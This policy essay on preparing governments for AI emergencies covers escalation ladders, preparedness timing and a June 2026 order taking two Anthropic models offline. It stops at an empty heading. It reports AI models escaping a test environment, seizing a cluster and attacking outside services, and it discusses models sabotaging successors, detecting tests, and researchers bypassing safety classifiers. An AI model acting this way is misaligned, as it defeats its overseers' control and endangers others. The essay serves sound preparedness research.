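# Preparing governments in advance to carry out strong responses to an AI emergency

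## Government responses that rise in steps, and what each step needs

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design and improve later AI systems. In its full form, a model proposes an experiment, writes the code, runs it, reads the results and decides what to try next, while people mostly watch. Companies already use their models for parts of this work. In August 2026, researchers at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, divided the skills involved into software engineering, which covers the code behind experiments and training runs, and "research taste", the judgment about which experiments are worth running.

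The evidence on engineering is fairly good. According to IFP, the length of software task that models can finish, measured by how long a person would take, has doubled roughly every seven months, so it more than triples each year. The evidence on taste is thinner. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, models from Anthropic, a leading AI company, improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time of five to seven days. Leaders at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI expect full automation by 2028. A simple model from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, forecasts that more than 99% of AI research tasks will be automated by 2032. In August 2026, it was still disputed whether any of this had sped up AI progress as a whole. Anthropic's own benchmarks pointed to a steeper trend since its recent Mythos models, but the research group Epoch AI saw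 no speedup in its independent benchmarks.

Governments have two reasons to care about the automation of AI development. The first is that people notice less as they hand over the work, and *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists accidents, misuse and sabotage by the AI agents themselves among the things they could miss. The second is that if new capabilities arrive every week instead of every few months, the people who build defenses against AI-assisted hacking or engineered viruses fall behind. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

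Stopping AI development would delay new medicines and economic growth, and few officials could defend doing so on weak evidence. But waiting for strong evidence may leave no time to act. A graded plan lets officials take less disruptive steps while the evidence is weak and keep the more disruptive ones for when it is stronger. IFP also fears that without a plan, a frightened public will demand action and get something crude, such as a broad ban on new data centers.

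An escalation ladder is a planned series of government responses, each stronger than the last, tied to rising evidence of danger. Each response is a rung, and the evidence or event meant to set it off is its trigger. Some frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, already have similar plans for their own conduct. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes their safety policies as linking tests for dangerous capabilities to tiers of safety measures planned in advance.

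The trigger for a government response can be set low or high. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would set a low one by requiring developers to report any internal model that can, unprompted, materially speed up or automate AI research. The trigger is much higher in a hypothetical emergency from *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), where a new model seems to be speeding up its developer's research tenfold, compared with two or three times for its predecessor. For a government-led project, at least, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) offers a sensible rule for spacing triggers. The threshold for reporting a capability should be lower than the one at which the risk becomes unacceptable, so that officials hear of a problem before they have to act on it.

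No one has yet precisely defined the triggers for the higher steps. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when an AI system slipping out of human control should trigger an emergency response. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no working criteria for when a country should raise an AI incident with other countries.

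### The bodies that would do the work

Someone has to notice a trigger and respond to it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests models for the Commerce Department, mostly under voluntary agreements with developers. The National Security Agency (NSA) handles signals intelligence and the security of classified networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs cyber defense for most of the civilian federal government. Several of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and three are nuclear weapons laboratories with classified facilities. Two presidential directives of June 2026, an executive order and a national security memorandum, assign much of the American work, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US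 government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. Britain's counterpart to CAISI is the AI Security Institute (AISI).

### An illustrative ladder

The table lists six steps, from the mildest response to the most severe. It combines what various proposals call for at each step, and is an illustration rather than any government's policy.

| Rung | Staff | Model access | Facilities | Computing power | Legal authority | Procedure |
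|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine questions to developers | A few officials who understand AI research | None | Offices and a hotline | None | None if developers cooperate; otherwise a reporting law | Interview schedule; a rule on who hears of a worrying answer |
| 2. Closer testing | A team of evaluators, some with security clearances | The model before release, including a version without safeguards | Secure test site; a classified environment for weapons-related tests | Enough to run the model through long tests | Agreement with the developer, or a testing mandate | Test plan, deadline, form of report |
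| 3. Evaluators inside a company | A standing team for each company, independent of it | Employee-like: internal models, logs, staff | Workspace at the company; secure link to the agency | The company's own, on the evaluators' request | Contract, or a power of inspection with penalties | Rules on secrecy and on raising an alarm |
| 4. Restricting release | The above, plus lawyers and specialists in the particular threat | The model and each attempted fix | Test sites with room for urgent work | Enough to retest revised versions quickly | Power to block, limit or withdraw a release | Written order, appeal, conditions for lifting it |
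| 5. Restricting internal use | Auditors who can tell AI research from other work | Continuous records of what internal models do | Monitoring inside company data centers | Enough to run AI monitors over those records | Power over conduct inside a company, before any release | Definition of the barred uses; exemptions; spot checks |
| 6. Halting training | Inspectors, chip engineers, security teams, diplomats | Control over the model weights; training records | Every large data center; secure storage for weights | Inventory of chips and tools to check their use | Emergency power to stop a run and enter a site | Playbook for the first hours; checks; conditions for restart |

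The lowest step needs few resources. Wasil and colleagues proposed interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the top three to five developers, because those researchers are often the first to see an unexpected jump in AI ability. They also proposed a hotline with staff who could recognize a report of an AI emergency. This step is weak because developers choose how much to tell, and the law requires little of them. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. IFP points out that neither of the two main state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

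Testing gives officials firmer evidence than answers to their questions, but a test of the finished model comes late. The July incident arose much earlier in development, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) used it to argue that testers have to work inside the company. A misaligned model could sabotage its successor long before the public sees either. Much also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested.

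Wasil and colleagues based their version of the third step on nuclear safety, where government inspectors are resident at the plant. So far, the arrangements for AI are private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic wants its evaluators to understand frontier models and how tests of them go wrong, to hold no equity in the company, and not to depend on it for money. People who meet all these requirements must be scarce, since many of those who know the models best work for the companies and own shares in them. OpenAI signed up four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

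At the fourth step, the government begins to prohibit things. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests covering automated AI research, hacking and biological weapons, and for a government power to block dangerous models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). When a developer submits a fix for a blocked model, the agency must have it tested quickly, or the block becomes a ban by default. Blocking public release also doesn't stop automated research, because the developer can still use the model internally.

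The fifth step is to set "speed limits" on AI systems improving their successors, which Amodei (2026) included in his outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The most detailed designs are in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one, a company must spend at least 70% of its computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would have trouble telling safety research from research that makes models more capable, so the company would have to publish nearly all of its safety work. It would then gain little by passing off other research as safety work, because competitors could read it. In another design, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may help with AI research. That rule is simpler to state, but auditors must then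 judge whether a model's activity counts as AI research.

For the highest step, Wasil and colleagues listed what the federal government should do within 48 hours of detecting runaway progress: halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights (the numbers learned in training, which anyone who holds them can use to run the model) and bring AI and national security experts together. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A government that stops a training run early therefore has a small number of very large data centers to watch, but if it waits until the dangerous model exists, it must worry about every small cluster that could run a copy and may be unable to prove to other states that all the copies are gone.

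A halt also gets harder to police the longer it lasts, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Estimates of the drop range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, so a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take between about 170 and 3,300 a year from now. Barnett therefore thinks a halt of more than a few months would need limits on research as well as on chips.

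Stronger responses do not always need more preparation. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could make American companies slow down today with almost no further preparation, starting with a temporary pause, the crudest measure, and moving on to finer ones. IFP also accepts that domestic enforcement may be feasible now through the threat of legal action alone. Both are probably right about ordering a halt, since a government needs only a valid order and a penalty that hurts to stop a handful of American companies that obey the law. The halt in the last row of the table is more demanding, because officials must be able to check it, the weights must stay safe while it lasts, and someone competent must determine when it should end. According to Barnett's analysis, a state needs largely the same monitoring to slow or steer AI development as it does to stop it. Much of the preparation may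 therefore be needed by the fifth rung.

### Authority and capacity

The table separates the legal authority a state needs to take a step at all from the capacities, listed in the other columns, that it needs to take the step well. A government can have the authority without the capacity, or the reverse.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal under which CAISI would have to test every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Even the testing requirement would therefore bind developers only if CAISI had the staff and tools to finish on time. Staffing is already a problem at CISA, which can issue binding cyber defense orders to civilian federal agencies. Horizon reported that by June 2026 CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year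 and was on its third acting director.

The evaluators now working inside AI companies have skill and access but no power to compel anything. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which covers internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, is voluntary, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Amodei had compared METR's role to that of bank supervisors. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that bank supervisors have an effect only because they are backed by serious government penalties. He is right about compulsion, but such evaluators can still be useful to a government, because an official with full power to halt a training run still needs someone who knows what the company is running.

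The Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, divides capacity into situational awareness, policy agility and incident response (CNAS, 2025). The lower steps rely mostly on situational awareness and the upper steps on incident response. A step is executable if a government could carry it out competently in the time that a warning leaves. Hiring experts, getting them security clearances and building secure sites all take a long time, so there is a clear case for doing them before any trigger. IFP estimates that one part of this capacity, CAISI, needs at least 184 staff and $84 million a year.

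## The argument that strong steps need capacity built in advance

The case for hiring experts and building secure sites before any trigger rests on three premises and a conclusion.

1. A warning leaves a government limited time to act.
2. A strong rung needs several components at once, such as experts, access to the model and a secure place to work.
3. Each component takes longer to build than the warning leaves.
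4. So a government that has not prepared a strong rung beforehand either cannot take it or takes it badly.

The third premise claims more than the argument needs. A willing company might grant access to its model in an afternoon, but if the only people who can test it must wait nine months for clearances, the test won't happen in time. One slow component is enough to hold up a step, provided that the step can't be carried out without it. The argument therefore depends heavily on the second premise.

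The first premise rests mostly on judgment. Wasil and colleagues, whose 2024 study is an early statement of this approach, thought the federal government might have only days or weeks to respond to an AI emergency. Winter and Bullock (2026) write in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, that it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers. If both estimates are roughly right, a government that waits to prepare until the danger is unmistakable will not be ready in time.

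Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, tried to check the other premises. They wrote a library of crisis scenarios, listed 65 tasks a government might have to do in them, such as cutting off a deployed model, and rated 13 of these. For each pairing of task and scenario, they asked whether a competent government could do the task in time without specific preparation, and whether the response would fail without that task. They judged that 12 of the 13 tasks generally needed preparation. Some scenarios in which AI escapes human control required as many as 12 of the 13 at once, so the response would fail if the government failed at just one of them.

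These ratings are structured opinion. The team rated each task itself, at most twice, and concedes that a rating is an informed guess where no state has ever acted. The differences between threats may be more reliable than the absolute levels. The gap between what the scenarios demanded and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control but 36% for AI-enabled cyberattacks, where existing agencies can do part of the work. So the argument looks stronger for loss of control than for cyberattacks.

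### The timing condition

Activation time is the time from a decision to act until the needed people, access or equipment are working. Call the warning time W and the activation times of the n components a₁ to aₙ. If the government builds all the components in parallel, the slowest one sets the pace, and the rung is ready in time only if

max(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) < W.

If each component has to wait for the one before it, the delays add up, and the condition becomes

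a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ < W.

Most real preparations mix the two, so the longest chain of dependent tasks determines how long they take. A government that meets the condition has only put its people and equipment in place, and it still has to do the work itself in whatever remains of W.

Suppose a warning leaves eight weeks, and the government needs outside experts to test a model in a classified environment. Planners of an American reserve of such experts must allow three to six months for hiring and six months to over a year for a top-level clearance.

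| Starting point | Hiring and clearance in parallel | One after the other | Ready within eight weeks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one hired or cleared | 26 to 52 weeks or more | 39 to 78 weeks or more | No |
| Experts cleared but not hired | 13 to 26 weeks | 13 to 26 weeks | No |
| Experts cleared and under contract | About 2 weeks | About 2 weeks | Yes |

The two weeks in the last row are an assumed time for calling people in and briefing them, which leaves six weeks for the testing. A planner could easily overlook the middle row. A list of cleared experts is of little use if each must then go through ordinary hiring. Cutting the longest clearances from a year to six months would be a considerable reform, but it would not help here.

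A government can also lengthen W by setting its triggers lower. This causes more false alarms, and each one does more harm when the step it sets off is more disruptive.

### The chance that everything is ready

Components that a government expects to prepare quickly enough may still not be ready when they are needed. Suppose a step requires five components (experts, model access, a secure facility, computing power and a rehearsed procedure), and each has a 0.8 probability of being ready when the warning comes. If they fail independently, the probability that all five are ready is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the government would be unable to carry out the step about two times in three. Making one component certain to be ready would raise the probability only to 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. For an overall probability of 0.8, each component would need a probability of about 0.96.

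The assumption that the five components fail independently is convenient but probably false. If they share a single cause of failure, so that either all five fail or none do, the probability that all are ready rises to 0.8. The probability that none are ready also rises, from 0.2⁵ (about 1 in 3,000) to 1 in 5.

Lapsing laws are a plausible shared cause. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, the CNAS report on American preparedness (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), describes two lapses on September 30, 2025. Key powers under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, expired that day, as did the legal protection for companies that share data on cyber threats. Congress had renewed neither by November 1.

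Components can also compete. If the test team and the inspection team both need the same few experts, staffing one leaves the other short, and the probability of having all five components falls below 0.33. In the extreme case where no two components ever fail together, the probability that one fails is the sum of the five failure probabilities of 0.2, which is 1, so a component is always missing.

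### The 2024 study and what has changed since

Wasil and colleagues borrowed their approach from fields such as counterterrorism and pandemic preparedness, where planners know the kind of threat but not its details or date. Their method has five steps: name a threat, write a plausible story of how it could arise, ask how officials would detect it, ask how they could respond to it or prevent it, and list the gaps. The stories only have to be plausible, so officials don't have to argue over probabilities that no one can settle.

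The study has three main stories. In the first, a developer under competitive pressure hands most of its research to a new model, its staff stop understanding the experiments, and the company loses control. In the second, the developer sees the danger and plans a pause, but a foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help. In the third, a company publishes the weights of a model that has passed its safety tests, and within months someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards that kept it from helping to make biological weapons.

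Wasil and colleagues described much of a response only for the first story. For the other two they turned to prevention, because no one can take back stolen or published weights. Under the timing condition, a government that starts counting at the theft or release has already used up nearly all of W.

They found gaps at every stage. Under the reporting rules of the time, a company had to share the results of its safety tests, but not a worrying ability its researchers happened to notice midway through development. A junior official who heard of it might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not see why an AI's skill at AI research is a security matter. Even if the news reached the right people, they would have had no set plan to follow.

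Besides the interviews, hotline and resident inspectors, Wasil and colleagues recommended an AI emergency preparedness office, modeled on the White House office for pandemics. They also called for written plans with triggers and contact details, regular drills, a clearer division of work among agencies and stronger protection of model weights. Their study supports the first two premises better than the third, because they reasoned from hypothetical cases and did not measure how long any of this would take to build.

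Some of what they asked for has since appeared. CISA ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented emergency. It used the second to test a draft playbook, or written response procedure, with AI companies (CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*). Lawmakers have also begun to address loss of control, a term that Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found in California's SB 53, in a Senate bill and in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In China, President Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for systems of "early risk warning and emergency response" (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

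Wasil and colleagues wanted to strengthen reporting rules that came from an executive order by President Biden, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. In their first story, the company's safety staff worry that the model may soon hack its way out of a secure research environment. OpenAI's models did much the same in July 2026.

### American preparedness in late 2025

Egan and colleagues share the Trump administration's wish for fast AI innovation and argue for preparation partly to protect it. They cite nuclear power as a precedent. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years, even though the Three Mile Island accident killed no one.

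Their figures mainly concern the third premise. An ordinary federal regulation can take two to three years from proposal to final rule. By contrast, the length of software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days between Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI and the action plan it commissioned.

CAISI received only $10 million to $20 million in fiscal year 2025, while its British counterpart was due to receive $88 million for 2026. Egan and colleagues recommended $59.2 million a year, somewhat less than IFP's later estimate. Pay is also a problem. The highest salary in the government's budget for AI evaluations was $164,000 a year, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 plus equity for a role on its own evaluation team.

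They proposed a standing working group on AI and national security, under the White House science office and the National Security Council, with quarterly reports to Congress. They also wanted two kinds of playbook, one for handling an incident and one listing the legal powers available for changing policy quickly. The legal playbook seems well worth the effort, since it takes lawyers and officials some months of work and needs no laboratory. Other preparations lie outside AI. If models make biological weapons easier to build, for example, the government will have to expand its biodefenses, which takes time however good its AI testers are.

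### Cost, abuse, surprise and improvisation

A standing force costs money every year, even when nothing happens. Winter and Bullock reply that the spending would be justified even if there were a 95% chance of wasting it, because AI may change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That reasoning would support almost any program with a small chance of helping, and it doesn't help officials choose among them. It also ignores the shortage of experts, since those waiting for an emergency are not doing other safety work. Still, cost is a weak objection to a body like CAISI, because the budget that Egan and colleagues proposed for it equals about 0.05% of American private investment in AI in 2024.

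A more serious worry is that capacity built in advance will go out of date. Egan and colleagues found that the US National Cyber Incident Response Plan went eight years without a substantive revision while the threats it covered changed dramatically. Mengesha and colleagues describe how 15 national planning scenarios from the mid-2000s, 12 of them about terrorism, kept shaping the list of American emergency capabilities long after the threats had changed. They want governments to review their plans at points agreed in advance. Regular use is probably a better safeguard, because a team that routinely tests every new model soon notices when its methods no longer work.

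Another objection is that governments are more likely to use emergency powers if they already have them. Since 1976, American presidents have declared 71 national emergencies under the main emergency statute, and they relied chiefly on one law, which lets them restrict foreign transactions, in 65 of them. When Biden used the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report on their models, critics complained that he was stretching a defense law into peacetime regulation. Winter and Bullock accept that it is reasonable to fear giving unaccountable agencies power over AI. They would limit what Congress delegates and keep the agencies under congressional and White House oversight. They also expect a better-informed government to act less heavy-handedly in an emergency.

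These precedents concern legal powers, but much standby capacity consists of people and buildings. A president would find little to abuse in a team of security-cleared model testers. The worry is greater for the most drastic steps, such as shutting down networks or power. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that leaders will more readily authorize such steps if they know that society can bear the damage. He counts this as a benefit of preparation, and it is one when the alarm is real. But the same preparation also makes it easier to take these steps in response to a false alarm or on a pretext.

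Governments may also prepare for the wrong emergency. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government's plans for it did not cover a disease that spreads through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare functions that help in many different crises. They chose their scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, and found that two functions, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried.

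The result was different under a rule that counted only measures that would change the course of a crisis. Mobilizing institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system qualified in 32%, the highest share of any measure. The numbers are illustrative, but they probably reflect a real difficulty. Preparations that suit almost any emergency, such as naming a lead agency, are cheap and safe to make now, but they seldom stop a dangerous system. The measures that might stop one are more specialized, so they depend more on correctly predicting the emergency.

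Finally, a partly prepared state may still be able to deter harmful actions or improvise a response. Gruetzemacher suggests that credible containment plans could deter even a hostile AI system by making it less sure that a takeover would succeed. This is speculative, and it would work only if the system weighed its chances and believed the plans. Deterring companies is more plausible, since the threat of legal action may be enough to make them cautious.

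Governments sometimes improvise well, but they may rely on existing procedures and powers to do so. Congress used fast-track procedures to pass the CARES Act, the American relief package for the COVID-19 pandemic, slightly over a week after negotiations began. In 2024, CISA used a power dating from 2014 to order civilian agencies to disconnect a vulnerable piece of network software within two days, and the agencies were used to following its orders. The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline is a harder case for the argument, because the government improvised it and it worked at once.

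Quick orders of this kind suggest that a government could get around the timing condition by improvising a crude halt, then using the time gained to hire and clear staff and build what it lacks. But each component still missing would prolong the halt, along with the economic damage and the pressure to lift it before anyone has established that the model is safe.

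## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The order of June 12, 2026 is the closest thing yet to a test of improvised government power over an advanced AI model. Officials signed it about a day after the first warning. It stayed in force for 18 days while the Commerce Department and Anthropic worked out how to end it. It belongs on the fourth rung of the ladder, restricting release.

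Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled experts. Anthropic therefore gave it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a program in which organizations use the model to fix flaws in their own software before attackers find them. Fable 5 was for everyone else, and its main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, to leave a safety margin in case a user got slightly past them.

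In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic, American officials, Britain's AISI and several private groups spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source close to the company, that Anthropic had notified the American government several times of the planned release and that no one objected.

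### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on June 9. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon reported this to Anthropic.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the news reached the cabinet almost by accident. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks threatened the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was also worried about the hacking skills of other companies'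 models. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

The two sides give different accounts of how much notice Anthropic got on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. Herrera and Nolan report that officials would also have accepted a fix. That was hardly feasible, since Anthropic did not announce a fix until 18 days later.

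The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had switched off both models for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the order a misunderstanding and objected that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

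### Why an export rule cut off Americans

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, usually works from a public list of items that need a license. It can act faster by sending a single company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring a license for a particular item. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that such a letter needs no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. S&P Global (2026) reported from the hearing that the June letter had gone through no interagency review.

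US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The Commerce Department extended this idea to the use of a model. On that reading, if a French engineer in California asks Fable a question and gets an answer, Anthropic has exported something to France. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so the only sure way to comply was to stop answering all users. The order also applied to the company's own foreign employees.

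The legal argument is weak where it treats using a model as a release of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users see only a model's replies, not its weights or code, and that BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The Commerce Department would probably point to distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on the replies to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the rules exclude finished programs from deemed exports even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from them.

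Lutnick also relied on a provision about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, although his order covered foreign nationals from all countries. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and the Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later. Anthropic complied and negotiated, but a developer more inclined to fight might have asked a court to suspend the order. Anthropic's cooperation was therefore a large part of why the order took effect so quickly on June 12.

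### How the order ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that weekend that the issue was serious but "should be easily resolved". But officials reportedly wanted safeguards that no one could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can provide. The talks had stalled by Tuesday.

Lutnick first eased the order on June 26, when he allowed a list of trusted organizations to use Mythos 5 again. The list covered major American companies and government agencies (Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026)). Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could use the model too. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", an export-control term for the risk that something reaches people who aren't supposed to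 have it, and that the safeguards were now appropriate (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier on the behavior described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless coding work than before. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well Fable would resist a new one.

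CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers had a high opinion of the old safeguards, whose weakness had prompted the order. Anthropic also repeated Amazon's work using other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others can check it.

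The company made four commitments alongside the fix:

- It would give designated agencies early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own staff on hand during the tests.
- It would tell the government quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
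- It would work toward a common, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Several of these are standby capacity that the government obtained as a by-product of a crude order. Anthropic presented them partly as an extension of nearly two years of collaboration on testing.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses. The draft rates a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could find it. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, Amazon's finding would score close to zero on the first measure. On June 12, neither officials nor companies had an agreed scale of this kind.

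### GPT-5.6 and the charge of licensing in practice

On June 26, the same day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. On July 8 the administration cleared a broad launch.

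Critics concluded that American developers now need permission to release their best models. Trump's executive order of June 2 had set up voluntary testing and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government nonetheless acts as a licensing body, because it decides what standards a model must meet, who may have it early, and when the public gets it. The Center is liberal, but on June 26 the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the executive order an involuntary preapproval regime in practice.

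Officials' statements support the charge, because they give companies little reason to treat the process as optional. One official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the path in the executive order.

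It may be too generous to call this a licensing system, because a developer applying for a license can usually read the criteria and appeal a refusal. Anthropic and OpenAI could do neither when they were restricted in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact. In August, the White House said it would keep its new framework for reviewing models secret (De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Adam Conner, who had also written the Center's article, published *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* in Lawfare. Conner (2026) listed even the question of which models the framework covers as unresolved.

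Most of these critics accept that the government should have some power to stop a release. Conner wants Congress to authorize temporary restrictions, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also wants such orders to follow a process set out in law.

### Precaution, misunderstanding or political pressure

Those who see the order as a justified precaution can cite concerns about foreign access as well as Amazon's report. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, that would get Mythos, and the administration approved it. According to Herrera and Nolan, who cite the Washington Post, the company then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut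 off such a firm soon after the government asked. Even so, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also lists unauthorized Chinese access among the administration's reported concerns.

These worries about who Mythos 5's partners were explain why the order covered that model much better than Amazon's report does. A bypass of Fable's safeguards is a poor reason to restrict Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to begin with and went only to selected partners. The worries also fit the way the order ended, since Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first, to a list of named organizations.

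Anthropic's view that officials misunderstood Amazon's findings is persuasive about the bypass itself. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with its contents. On the government's side, Kessler denied that a phone call led to the order and said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem when the company could have fixed it or paused access.

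The argument that the order was political pressure rests on Anthropic's history with the administration. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The administration responded by telling federal agencies to stop using the models and by calling the company a "supply chain risk", a label no American business had received before. A column in Fortune (2026) described the June order as another arbitrary use of power to punish a company that had broken no law. But two weeks later the administration also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6, even though Altman had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit on June 17. This counts against punishment as the main motive. Still, OpenAI received only a request, while Anthropic was threatened with prosecution.

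Each of the three readings probably explains part of what happened. Fear about who was getting Mythos gave officials a reason to act, and they seem to have overestimated the importance of Amazon's finding when it arrived. The bad relations may explain the 90 minutes.

### What the government could and could not improvise

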